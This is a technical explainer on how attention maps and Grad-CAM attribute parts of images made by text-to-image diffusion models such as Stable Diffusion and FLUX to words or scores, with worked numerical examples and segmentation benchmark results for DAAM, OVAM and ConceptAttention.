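# Attention maps and Grad-CAM for finding vulnerable regions and concept dependence in text-to-image diffusion models

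## How a text-to-image diffusion model uses words

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image is left. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI published in 2022, and the newer FLUX from Black Forest Labs. These models can leave out an object that the prompt names or produce something that nobody asked for.

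Researchers often use attribution maps to explain a diffusion model's output. These are heat maps that assign each location in an image a share of responsibility for something, such as the effect of a single word. Some are made from attention weights, which the model already computes while generating the image. Others, such as Grad-CAM maps, are made from the gradient of a chosen score. Attention weights are easy to collect but also easy to read too much into, and much of the misreading comes from misunderstanding where in the model the weights arise and what they sum to.

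### From prompt to picture

In *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, Xiao and Legrady (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 using sixty prompts, including "a red apple on a wooden table". Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a latent diffusion model, a design introduced by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens go to the text encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP has room for 77 tokens. A start token fills the first position, the seven words of the apple prompt fill the next seven, an end token follows, and padding fills the remaining 68. The encoder turns each position into a vector that can also include information from earlier positions, so the vector for "apple"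 contains some information about "red". Information flows only from left to right, so the start token's vector is the same for every prompt, while the end token's vector can include information from the whole prompt. Language models mask padding so that it has no effect, but *Padding Tone* (2025) points out that image models can use it like any other token.

The picture begins as a small grid of random numbers called a latent. Rombach and colleagues trained an autoencoder, which uses one network (the encoder) to compress an image and another (the decoder) to restore it. They ran the diffusion process in the compressed space because it takes far less computation there. Stable Diffusion shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell corresponds roughly to one patch of the final picture, so a map of the latent can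 be laid over the image.

Next comes the denoiser. In training it receives the latent of a real image with random noise ε mixed in, together with the encoded caption, and it learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, y is the caption and τ is the text encoder. To generate a new image the process runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts some of it and repeats. Xiao and Legrady used 30 such denoising steps. After the last step the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The words enter at every denoising step, but the decoder never receives them, so a flaw that arises in decoding will leave no trace in any attention map.

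### Seeds and guidance

The seed is the number that fixes the random starting noise. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), Hertz, Mokady and colleagues observed that Google's Imagen model produces drastically different pictures from the same prompt when the seed changes. Holding the seed fixed makes a picture reproducible, but it does not isolate the effect of a word. When the researchers kept the seed and changed "lemon cake" to other kinds of cake, the structure of the new pictures was hardly related to that of the original. Adding "white" before "dog" often changed the dog's shape. A single pair of pictures, with and without a word, is therefore weak evidence about what the word did, because almost any edit changes the rest of the scene too. Xiao and Legrady ran each prompt with the same 16 seeds and treated the seed as a random factor to average over.

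Guidance complicates the picture further. Left to itself, a conditional diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with a null token in a random share of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. (Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, blanked each of them independently with a probability of 46.4 per cent, which leaves no text at all in about a tenth of training steps.) At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

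ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(with prompt) − w · ε(without prompt)

Much of the literature writes the same rule differently, for example *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025):

ε̃ = ε(without prompt) + s · (ε(with prompt) − ε(without prompt))

The two conventions agree when s = 1 + w, so comparing settings across papers requires knowing which one each paper uses. In the second convention, as *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, a weight of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the plain conditional prediction, and anything above 1 pushes the image away from what the model would generate without a prompt. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces diversity.

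Xiao and Legrady set the guidance scale to 7.0. If the network predicts 0.4 at some cell without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the guided value is 0.4 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.1. The attention weights come from the pass with the prompt and don't reflect this multiplication, so a word with modest weights can still change the picture a lot.

### Cross-attention, and what its weights sum to

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt acts on the latent through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Suppose that at one such layer the image has N locations, each with a feature vector, and the prompt has M token vectors. Three matrices, which the model learned in training, convert these into three sets of vectors:

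- queries Q, one per image location, from the image features
- keys K, one per token, from the text
- values V, also one per token, from the text

The dot product of a location's query with a token's key is a score for how well the two match. The layer divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, since dot products of long vectors would otherwise grow so large that nearly all the weight went to one token. The softmax function then turns the scores at each location into positive weights:

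A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

or, for location i and token j,

A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The layer outputs AV, so location i receives Σ_j A_ij v_j, a weighted average of the token values, which then updates the features at that location. The cross-attention map of token j is column j of A, reshaped to the image grid. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel with their own weights, and the whole computation repeats at every denoising step. Each token therefore has one map for every combination of layer, head and step, and these maps must be combined to give a readable picture of a word's influence. One way to combine them is the word map in *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

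The sum in the denominator runs over tokens, so the weights of all the tokens add up to one at each image location. A single token's weights have no fixed total across the image. On a grid of 64 × 64 cells, the weights of "apple" could in principle total anything between 0 and 4,096.

For example, suppose a location has scaled scores of 2 for "apple", 1 for "table" and 0 for the start token. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weight of "apple" is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. If we add another token that also scores 2 there, perhaps "fruit", the weight of "apple" falls to 7.39 / 18.50, or 0.40. The map of "apple" gets dimmer at that location, although its score is unchanged and the location matches the word as well as before. (In a real model, the added token would also change the text encoder's vectors a little.) A dim map can therefore mean either that a word had little to do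 with a region or that other tokens also scored high there.

Tokens that the user didn't type, such as the start and end tokens, also compete for attention. The weights at each position in the image must add up to one, even in a patch of blank wall that no word describes. *Padding Tone* notes that in such cases language models often direct attention to the first token or to punctuation, which researchers call null attention. The start token of an image prompt is an obvious candidate for the same role. The end token, however, carries content. The study found that in Stable Diffusion XL the end token and the words of the prompt took substantial attention in the main areas of the image. Part of what the prompt contributes to the apple may therefore not appear in the attention map for "apple".

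Some researchers rescale the maps afterwards. To measure how concentrated a word's attention is, Xiao and Legrady divide each map by its sum over all pixels, which turns it into a distribution over the image. This is reasonable for their purpose, but readers can no longer tell a strong word from a weak one using the rescaled maps, so they need to know whether a published map has been rescaled.

### Joint attention in newer models

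The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it. It has cross-attention layers at several of these stages, so some attention maps are coarser than others. Stable Diffusion XL keeps this design but has a U-Net three times larger and a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). In all these versions, the text vectors stay fixed while image locations draw on them at every cross-attention layer and denoising step.

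Newer open models have largely moved to diffusion transformers. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among them. (These models also tend to use rectified flow, a training scheme with a straight path between noise and image, but they still generate in repeated steps, and most writers go on calling them diffusion models.) Esser and colleagues cut the latent of Stable Diffusion 3 into patches of 2 × 2 cells and make each patch an image token. For a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels that comes to 4,096 image tokens. The text adds 154 more: 77 positions from two CLIP encoders, whose vectors they join at each position, and 77 from T5, a large language model. Text and image have separate weight matrices, but they enter one attention operation together:

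A = softmax([Q_text; Q_image] [K_text; K_image]ᵀ / √d)

*Seg4Diff* (2025) divides this large matrix into four blocks by query and key: image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text. The image-to-text block, with image queries and text keys, is the most similar to the old cross-attention map. But its rows no longer sum to one, because each image token spreads its weight over all text and image tokens under a single softmax, as *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also explains. If the weights in the example above were even, the whole prompt would receive 154/4,250 of each image token's weight, or 3.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent by construction in a cross-attention layer. Raw values from the two kinds of model are therefore not comparable.

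Researchers also define attention maps differently, so "the attention map for apple" can refer to different quantities in different papers. For these transformers, *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) defines the raw cross-attention map with prompt queries and image keys, and applies the softmax over the image patches. Each word's weights therefore sum to one over the image, whereas in the U-Net the weights at each image position sum to one over the words.

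Each block also updates the text vectors along with the image vectors, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so by a late layer the vector that began as "apple" has absorbed information from the picture and the other words. *Padding Tone* gives the clearest evidence that this has practical consequences. It replaced the prompt's own tokens in FLUX with blank padding before every attention block at every step, keeping only the padding positions that had passed through the network alongside the prompt. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the originals, compared with 0.46 for a blank prompt and 0.91 when only the prompt tokens were kept. For a cozy living room with a napping raccoon, the padding alone produced a cozy style but did not otherwise match the prompt well. A map of only the typed words in FLUX therefore leaves out tokens that affect the picture. The same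 study found that Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, which use cross-attention, ignore their padding.

Stable Diffusion 3 also condenses the CLIP output into a single vector for the whole prompt, which adjusts the scale and shift of the features in every block. This vector does not pass through attention weights, so attention maps cannot show its influence. A word such as "apple" also has more than one matching token in Stable Diffusion 3, because it occurs once in the CLIP part of the sequence and again in the T5 part. *DiTailed* (2026) notes that Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model instead, which changes the token list again.

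The two designs overlap somewhat. TIDE mentions that earlier diffusion transformers mainly used cross-attention, and Hertz and colleagues describe layers in Imagen, a U-Net model, that append the text to the keys and values of the image's own self-attention. How to read a map depends on which tokens share the softmax and whether the text vectors change, and the name of the architecture is only a rough guide to both.

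### What the maps require

These attention weights exist only inside the running model. To record them, Xiao and Legrady attached code to the generation process and saved the maps by step, layer and head. Closed services return only the finished picture, so nobody outside the company can draw attention maps for them. Tang and colleagues complained in 2022 that Google and OpenAI had withheld the weights of Imagen and DALL-E 2, and used Stable Diffusion because its weights were public. With a closed service, researchers can still vary the prompt and the seed, or run a separate classifier on the resulting pictures.

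Heat maps that look much alike can bear on different questions, and three of these are easy to confuse: which part of the picture the word "apple" affected, which part tends to fail in images from similar prompts, and whether an apple would have appeared on the table if the prompt had never mentioned it.

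## Cross-attention maps and where a word acts in an image

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 30 denoising steps produces 3,840 maps for the token "apple". Tang and colleagues merged such maps into one map per word, a method they called DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps). DAAM is still the usual point of comparison. Xiao and Legrady, for example, used it as their attribution baseline in 2026.

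### How DAAM builds a word map

DAAM first records the attention weights of the chosen word at every cross-attention layer, head and denoising step of one run. These arrays differ in size, because the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 work on grids of 64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 cells. DAAM enlarges each array to the size of the finished picture by bicubic interpolation, which estimates every new pixel from a four-by-four block of neighbouring cells. It then adds the enlarged arrays pixel by pixel:

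D_k[x, y] = Σ_{i,t,h} F̃_{i,t,h,k}[x, y]

Here F̃_{i,t,h,k} is the enlarged array of word k at layer i, step t and head h. The sum includes layers from both halves of the U-Net. All the weights lie between 0 and 1, so the arrays cannot cancel.

The result is a soft map with a value at every pixel. To get a region with a definite border, DAAM keeps the pixels that reach a set fraction τ of the map's highest value:

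M_k[x, y] = 1 if D_k[x, y] ≥ τ · max D_k, and 0 otherwise

Suppose an invented picture has four patches, and the model has one layer, one step and two heads. The heads give "cat" the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2). The first list sums to one only by chance, since the weights sum to one over the tokens, not over the patches. Adding the two lists gives a word map of (1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3). A threshold of 0.4 times the maximum, which is 1.0 here, keeps the first two patches. A threshold of 0.3 keeps all four, and 0.7 keeps only the first. The size of the "cat region" therefore depends partly on a number the analyst picks, even when the attention weights stay the same.

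The cut-off is relative to each word's own maximum, so every word gets a region, however little attention it received. If all the numbers in the example were a hundred times smaller, the mask would be the same. Tang and colleagues show a clearly visible map for a comma, but they warn that its absolute magnitude is weak and that they scaled each map separately for display.

Enlarging the maps also makes them look more precise than they are. In a 512 × 512 image, each cell of a 16 × 16 map covers 32 × 32 pixels, so any smooth outline within that block comes from interpolation.

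### Checking the maps against hand-drawn outlines

In 2022 Tang and colleagues tested whether the maps highlight the objects that the words name. They generated pictures with the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.0, using 30 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The prompts for the first 100 pictures were captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For another 100, they randomly swapped nouns among COCO captions to describe scenes that were probably absent from the training data. Two annotators then outlined by hand the objects in each picture that matched countable nouns in its prompt.

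The usual score for such a comparison is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by at least one of them. Suppose an annotator marks the cat as filling patches 1, 2 and 3 of the invented picture. The mask for a threshold of 0.4 contains patches 1 and 2. The two regions share two patches and together cover three, so the IoU is 2/3, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.3 gives 3/4, and 0.7 gives 1/3. Most papers report the mean IoU over many masks, called mIoU, as a percentage.

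Tang and colleagues reported two versions of it, one for nouns among the 80 object classes that COCO labels and one for all nouns:

| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (supervised) | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg (supervised, accepts any text) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
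| Whole picture as the mask | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| PiCIE + H (unsupervised) | 31.3 | 25.2 | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| STEGO (unsupervised) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, threshold 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |

DAAM's best result, 64.8, is more than three times the score for marking the whole picture, although the model had no training in outlining objects. It is still about 19 points below Mask2Former, which was trained on hand-drawn COCO masks. Mask2Former falls behind on the full list of nouns only because it cannot output a class outside its 80. CLIPSeg has no such limit, and it beats DAAM in every column. DAAM's lead over the unsupervised methods is less impressive because DAAM receives the prompt, which names the objects to find, an explanation Tang and colleagues also suggest.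 They write that a threshold of 0.4 works best throughout, but 0.3 scores slightly higher in the last column.

The annotators outlined only objects that appeared in the image, so the scores don't cover maps for words whose objects the model left out. Those are often the maps that someone investigating a failure most wants to see.

Outlines are of little use for words such as "running", because it is unclear whether they should include only the legs or the swinging arms as well. Tang and colleagues therefore used human ratings for these words. They sampled 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech and generated a picture and a map for each of the 2,800 words. Three crowdworkers then rated how well each map reflected its word, on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". They could also mark a word as too abstract to judge, and an example was removed if even one worker did so.

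Of the six parts of speech with enough ratings left, adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns came close to "good" or slightly above it, while numerals and adverbs were nearer to "fair". More than 80 per cent of the maps for numerals and adverbs were rated at least "fair", as were more than 90 per cent of the others. The ratings make it unlikely that the maps are meaningless blotches, which is what the researchers said they wanted to show. They are weaker evidence that a map belongs to its own word, because raters judged how well one map suited one word and didn't choose the best of several maps. Tang and colleagues concede that their map for "quickly" could just as well explain "running".

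They went on to use the maps to study how grammar relates to layout, and why models confuse similar objects.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

DAAM can only map words that are in the prompt. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", it produces no map for "mouth", although the monkey has a mouth. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit with a method called OVAM.

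OVAM uses two texts. The ordinary prompt produces the picture, and the researcher saves the image queries Q from every layer and step along the way. A second text, the attribution prompt, contains the word of interest, here "mouth". The model's text encoder turns it into vectors X′, and each layer's own key matrix turns those into keys K′. The saved queries and the new keys then give a new set of attention weights,

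A = softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d)

which OVAM resizes and adds up just as DAAM does. The attribution prompt supplies no values to the denoiser, so the picture stays as it was. When the two texts are identical, the result is the ordinary DAAM map, apart from a simpler method of interpolation.

The map shows where the image features match the word "mouth", not where the word affected the image, since "mouth" was never in the prompt that generated it. The softmax also runs over the tokens of the attribution prompt, so "mouth" alone and "a photograph of a mouth" can give different maps of the same image.

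For their tests, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues generated 600 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts of the form "A photograph of a" followed by one of the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC, a standard image benchmark. They made a harder set from 1,100 COCO captions. Three annotators labelled the main object in each picture. DAAM scored 66.2 mIoU on the simple set and 48.4 on the caption set, and OVAM scored 70.4 and 58.2.

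OVAM's higher scores come entirely from two clean-up steps. The first multiplies the map by the model's self-attention, which links image locations that belong together. The second uses a conditional random field, a procedure that moves the border of a mask towards visible edges. Without these steps, OVAM scores 66.2 and 48.4, the same as DAAM. Some captions imply an object without naming its class, so the researchers gave DAAM the open-vocabulary keys for this comparison. OVAM can map any word, but it is no more accurate than DAAM on the words that DAAM can handle.

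Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also tested how much the map depends on the choice of word. For each class, they took one picture with a hand-drawn mask and adjusted the text vector by gradient descent until its map fitted the mask, which took less than a minute. Replacing the class names with the adjusted vectors raised DAAM's score from 66.2 to 79.7 on the simple set and from 48.4 to 66.1 on the captions. The gain varied widely between classes. "Dog" rose from 77.9 to 79.0, while "person" rose from 22.7 to 56.9. A poor map for "person" therefore doesn't mean that the image features lack information about where the person is, since a better-chosen vector recovers much more of the figure from the same features. But the adjusted vector no longer represents the word the user typed, so its map is better evidence of where the person is than of how the word "person" affected the image.

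The same paper also qualifies DAAM's rule of adding together the maps from all layers and steps. Tang and colleagues had tried leaving out layers and steps, and concluded that all of them helped. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues agree about the steps, although with adjusted vectors a single step near the middle of the run did almost as well as the full sum. Their results for the layers differed. With ordinary class names, the coarse 16 × 16 layers alone scored 71.5 on the simple set, slightly better than all the layers together, while the 32 × 32 layers alone scored only 30.5. On the captions, leaving out the 32 × 32 layers raised the score from 58.2 to 60.3. The sharpest-looking arrays are not the most reliable, because the coarse layers lie deepest in the U-Net, where it mainly processes meaning.

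*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses OVAM to look for associations that a prompt doesn't state. It takes prompts that name a profession, maps both the profession and a word for gender or race that the prompt leaves out, and measures how much the two regions overlap. It also replaces DAAM's threshold with a quantile, which keeps a fixed share of the pixels. In the four-patch example, keeping the top half always returns two patches, whether the attention is concentrated on one of them or spread almost evenly. DAAM's rule would return a small region in the first case and nearly the whole picture in the second. Region size is therefore informative under DAAM's rule but not under the quantile rule, where the analyst sets it in advance.

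### Choosing among the heads

DAAM weights all heads equally, although different heads may respond to different things. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured which heads respond to which concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose 34 visual concepts, such as animals, colours and materials, and used the language model GPT-4o to list ten typical words for each. Then they generated 2,100 images of varied subjects.

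At every denoising step, and for each of the 128 heads, their procedure worked like a vote:

1. Draw one word at random for each concept, for example "white" for colour, and turn it into a key with the head's own key matrix.
2. Compute the attention weights between the head's image queries and all 34 words, with the softmax running over the words.
3. Average each word's weights over the whole picture.
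4. Add one point for this head to the concept whose word has the highest average.

With 50 steps per picture, each head assigns 105,000 points in total. A concept's head relevance vector lists the points it received from each of the 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128. A large entry means that the head often assigned its point to that concept rather than to one of the other 33. The vectors depend on which 34 concepts are on the list, because a head that mainly responds to something else still assigns every point to one of them.

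Park and colleagues tested the vectors by generating a picture repeatedly from the same prompt while multiplying the attention maps of more and more heads by −2, except those of the special tokens. They call this weakening, though a negative factor reverses a word's contribution instead of just muting it. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look was gone once they had weakened the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper was still visible until they had weakened 71. The similarity between picture and concept word, as measured by CLIP, showed the same pattern for nine concepts, with 30 to 150 pictures behind each data point. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after they had weakened 211 heads when they started with the most relevant, and stayed until the 711th when they started with the least relevant.

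This is better evidence than a good overlap score because the researchers changed the heads and saw the picture change. But it applies to heads, not to places in the image. They also caution that the heads least relevant to materials may matter a great deal to other concepts, so the rest of a picture can change while the copper stays the same.

The vectors can also help when a model depicts the wrong sense of a word. Stable Diffusion tends to paint lavender flowers even when the prompt clearly uses "lavender" as a colour. Park and colleagues rescaled the word's map in each head by twice the head's relevance to colour minus its relevance to plants. Over ten prompts of this kind, with ten seeds each, human judges found the wrong meaning in 63.0 per cent of the original pictures and 15.9 per cent of the corrected ones. The researchers chose prompts that often produce this error, so the 63.0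 per cent figure is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

If only some heads respond to animals, a word map for an animal might improve when the other heads are left out. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tried this with ten pictures of each of ten animals, all from the prompt "photo of a" plus the animal's name. For each picture they averaged the maps of only the heads most relevant to animals, and compared the result with a mask from Grounded-SAM, a separate segmentation system. The mean IoU, here as a fraction, was as follows:

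| Heads in the average | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat the 30 least relevant by a wide margin, which supports the claim that heads specialise. The improvement over DAAM is much less certain. At DAAM's best threshold, the method scores about two points higher than DAAM with 30 heads, but lower with 20 or 40. The researchers picked 30 because it did best on this same 100-picture benchmark, so some of the gain may come from tuning to those pictures. They tested only one model and only animals, and call their findings preliminary.

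Park and colleagues' most useful result may be their example of the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", for which the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The DAAM map of "mouse", which sums over all heads, covered both. A map from only the 30 heads most relevant to animals covered the animal, and one from the 30 heads most relevant to electronics covered the computer mouse. Unlike the full sum, these maps could show an investigator which sense of a word an unwanted object goes with.

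### ConceptAttention for diffusion transformers

DAAM needs only small changes to work on newer transformer models. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) extracts the text-image part of the joint attention map in models such as Stable Diffusion 3, then resizes and averages it as DAAM does. The choice of layers and heads still matters. *Seg4Diff* found strong agreement between image regions and word meanings at layer 9 of such a model. Individual heads in that layer attend to different parts of the same object, so leaving some out could remove parts of the object from its map.

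Mapping a word that is not in the prompt is harder. OVAM relies on text vectors that stay fixed, but a transformer updates them at every layer. *MMDiff* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult to map a new concept, because adding the concept to the prompt would change the image. ConceptAttention, by Helbling and colleagues, avoids this problem by sending extra words through the network without letting them affect the image.

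The user lists some concepts, each a single token, such as "cat" and "sky". The text encoder T5 gives each one a starting vector. At every layer, the model's own text matrices turn these vectors into queries, keys and values, and the concepts then draw on the image patches and on each other:

o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x; k_c]ᵀ) [v_x; v_c]

where x stands for the image patches and c for the concepts. The patches and the prompt tokens never draw on the concepts, so the picture comes out as it would have without them. The output o_c then updates the concept vectors with the same weights that the model applies to its prompt, which keeps them in a form that the next layer can use.

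Up to this point the method mostly extends OVAM to a new architecture. It differs in what it compares. DAAM and OVAM read the attention weights. ConceptAttention takes the outputs of the attention operation, that is, the mixture of values that each patch and each concept has received. It compares these by their dot products:

φ = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

and averages the result over layers. A patch gets a high value for "cat" if what it received resembles what the concept "cat" received. The softmax here runs over the concepts, so adding "dog" to the list can dim the map of "cat", just as an extra prompt token can dim the other words in cross-attention. The map of one concept therefore depends on which others the user thought of, and *RefAM* (2025) objects that the user has to name all the relevant concepts in advance.

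Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on real photographs. They encoded each one, added noise up to the middle of the noise schedule and passed it through the fast "Schnell" version of FLUX. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object, ConceptAttention reached 71.0 mIoU, while raw cross-attention from the same model reached 59.9. DAAM scored 64.6 with Stable Diffusion XL and 47.6 with Stable Diffusion 2. The comparison within FLUX is the most informative because only the read-out differs. When the concepts could not exchange information with each other, ConceptAttention's score fell from 71.0 to 62.0. The researchers suspect that this exchange reduces duplication between the concept vectors by pushing them apart.

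Photographs with one central object are a weak test of whether a map depends on its word, because a method can do well by finding whatever stands out. The attention maps of DINO, an image model that takes no text, scored 69.4 on the same set, within two points of ConceptAttention. The pictures of single animals in the study of selected heads have the same weakness. Helbling and colleagues also ran a harder test on 1,449 photographs from Pascal VOC, including scenes with several kinds of object, in which each patch was labelled with its highest-scoring concept. ConceptAttention reached 51.4, compared with 27.0 for raw cross-attention in FLUX and 11.0 for DAAM with Stable Diffusion XL. This is much stronger evidence that the maps distinguish between concepts. DAAM's very low score is probably partly due to the format, since the test directly compares its maps for different words, which have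 no common scale.

However, none of these photographs were generated from a prompt. The test shows that FLUX can recognise a cat in a picture it is given, but not what the word "cat" does while FLUX is generating one. The observer words are designed not to affect the picture. A ConceptAttention map for "apple" can show where the apple is in a generated image, but the map would probably look much the same whether "apple" or another word in the prompt had produced it.

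Later work has focused on producing maps with cleaner outlines. *RefAM* reports better segmentation scores than ConceptAttention, but notes that ConceptAttention was meant for understanding models, not for segmentation. *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical errors in ConceptAttention's maps. Objects have hollow middles, concepts bleed across edges, and the result changes with the denoising step used. The maps can also locate a horse correctly but label it as a cow, because the two words have similar vectors.

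Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the model holds the missing information and that the read-out loses it. They average the scores over several steps and add a comparison with typical image features of each class, collected from unlabelled photographs. Then they spread scores from high-confidence patches to patches with similar features. This raises ConceptAttention's mIoU by an average of 4.0 points over six benchmarks. The resulting maps are better for finding objects but could be worse for tracing the effect of a word. If the model used "cat" mainly to place the outline and then filled in the fur from the surrounding patches, the map with the hollow middle would show the word's effect more accurately.

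## Grad-CAM and the score it explains

A word map adds up attention weights whether or not they affected the picture. A Grad-CAM map marks the places whose features raise a single number chosen by the analyst, called the target score, such as a classifier's output for "unsafe". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method mainly to explain networks that classify photographs. An image generator has no class score, so the analyst has to choose some other score to explain. Most available scores come from a second network that had no part in making the picture.

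### From a score to a map

A convolutional classifier turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever a certain pattern appears, such as fur or a wheel. The last part of the network combines the channels into a score for each class. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to meaningful patterns, such as object parts, and still have a spatial layout, which is lost in the fully connected layers that follow.

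The method needs one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards:

1. Record the channels A^k at the chosen layer and the score y of the chosen class, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at every location of every channel, which is how fast the score rises as that value rises.
3. Average the gradients of each channel over all Z locations, to get one weight per channel.
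4. Add the channels together with these weights and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.

In symbols,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose a picture has four patches and the layer has two channels, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The gradients of the "cat" score are (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) for the first channel and (−0.1, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1) for the second. Averaging each channel's gradients gives weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum of the channels is (1, −0.25, −0.25, 0), and removing the negative values leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), so the map highlights only the first patch.

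Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because they probably mark other objects in the picture. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. But the finished map then shows zero both for the fourth patch, which had no bearing on the score, and for the second and third, which counted against it. Software also usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, so a picture that hardly affects the score can get a map as bright as any other.

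The averaging in the third step loses information too. If the first channel's gradients were (0, 0, 0, 2), its weight would still be 0.5 and the map would still highlight the first patch, even though a small change to the channel there would not change the score. LayerCAM, a later variant that Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, instead weights each location by its positive gradient, so its map would be empty in this case.

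Averaging the gradients loses nothing in classifiers that average each channel over the whole picture and then add up the averages with fixed weights w_k. The gradient is then w_k/Z at every location, and Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, as class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that works only on such networks. With more layers between the channels and the score, the weights are an approximation that holds for small changes. Eshghi and colleagues caution that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. A decisive feature can have a gradient near zero if a little more of it no longer raises the score.

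Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM maps find objects in the ImageNet localisation challenge of 2015. They kept the area above 15 per cent of each map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected part of that area. When only the network's first guess counted, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5 per cent of the pictures, compared with 57.2 per cent for CAM and 61.1 per cent for a method based on pixel gradients. The network named the wrong class for 30.4 per cent of the pictures, so much of the error came from the classifier. For another 26.1 per cent, the class was right but the box was wrong.

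A safety classifier with a single yes-or-no output typically gives a positive score for "unsafe" and a negative score for "safe". *Attention IoU* (2025), a study of bias in classifiers of face photographs, notes that standard Grad-CAM produces maps for single-output classifiers only when the prediction is positive. The study therefore uses the gradient of the score's absolute value, which reverses the sign of every weight when the score is negative. In the four-patch example, the weights would become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map would become (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0). The first patch would no longer be highlighted, and the two patches that had counted against "cat" would be. On a mixed set of images, using the absolute value will therefore produce maps of the evidence for "unsafe" in some images and for "safe" in others.

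### Choosing a score for a generated picture

The target can be any differentiable output, and Selvaraju and colleagues mention words in a caption and answers to questions as examples. For a generated picture there are three main candidates:

| Target score | Network whose features make the map | What the map describes |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier's output for the finished picture, such as "unsafe" or "fake" | The classifier | The judge: which parts of the picture raised its score |
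| An image-text matching score for the picture and its prompt | The matching model | The judge: which parts fit the text, according to that model |
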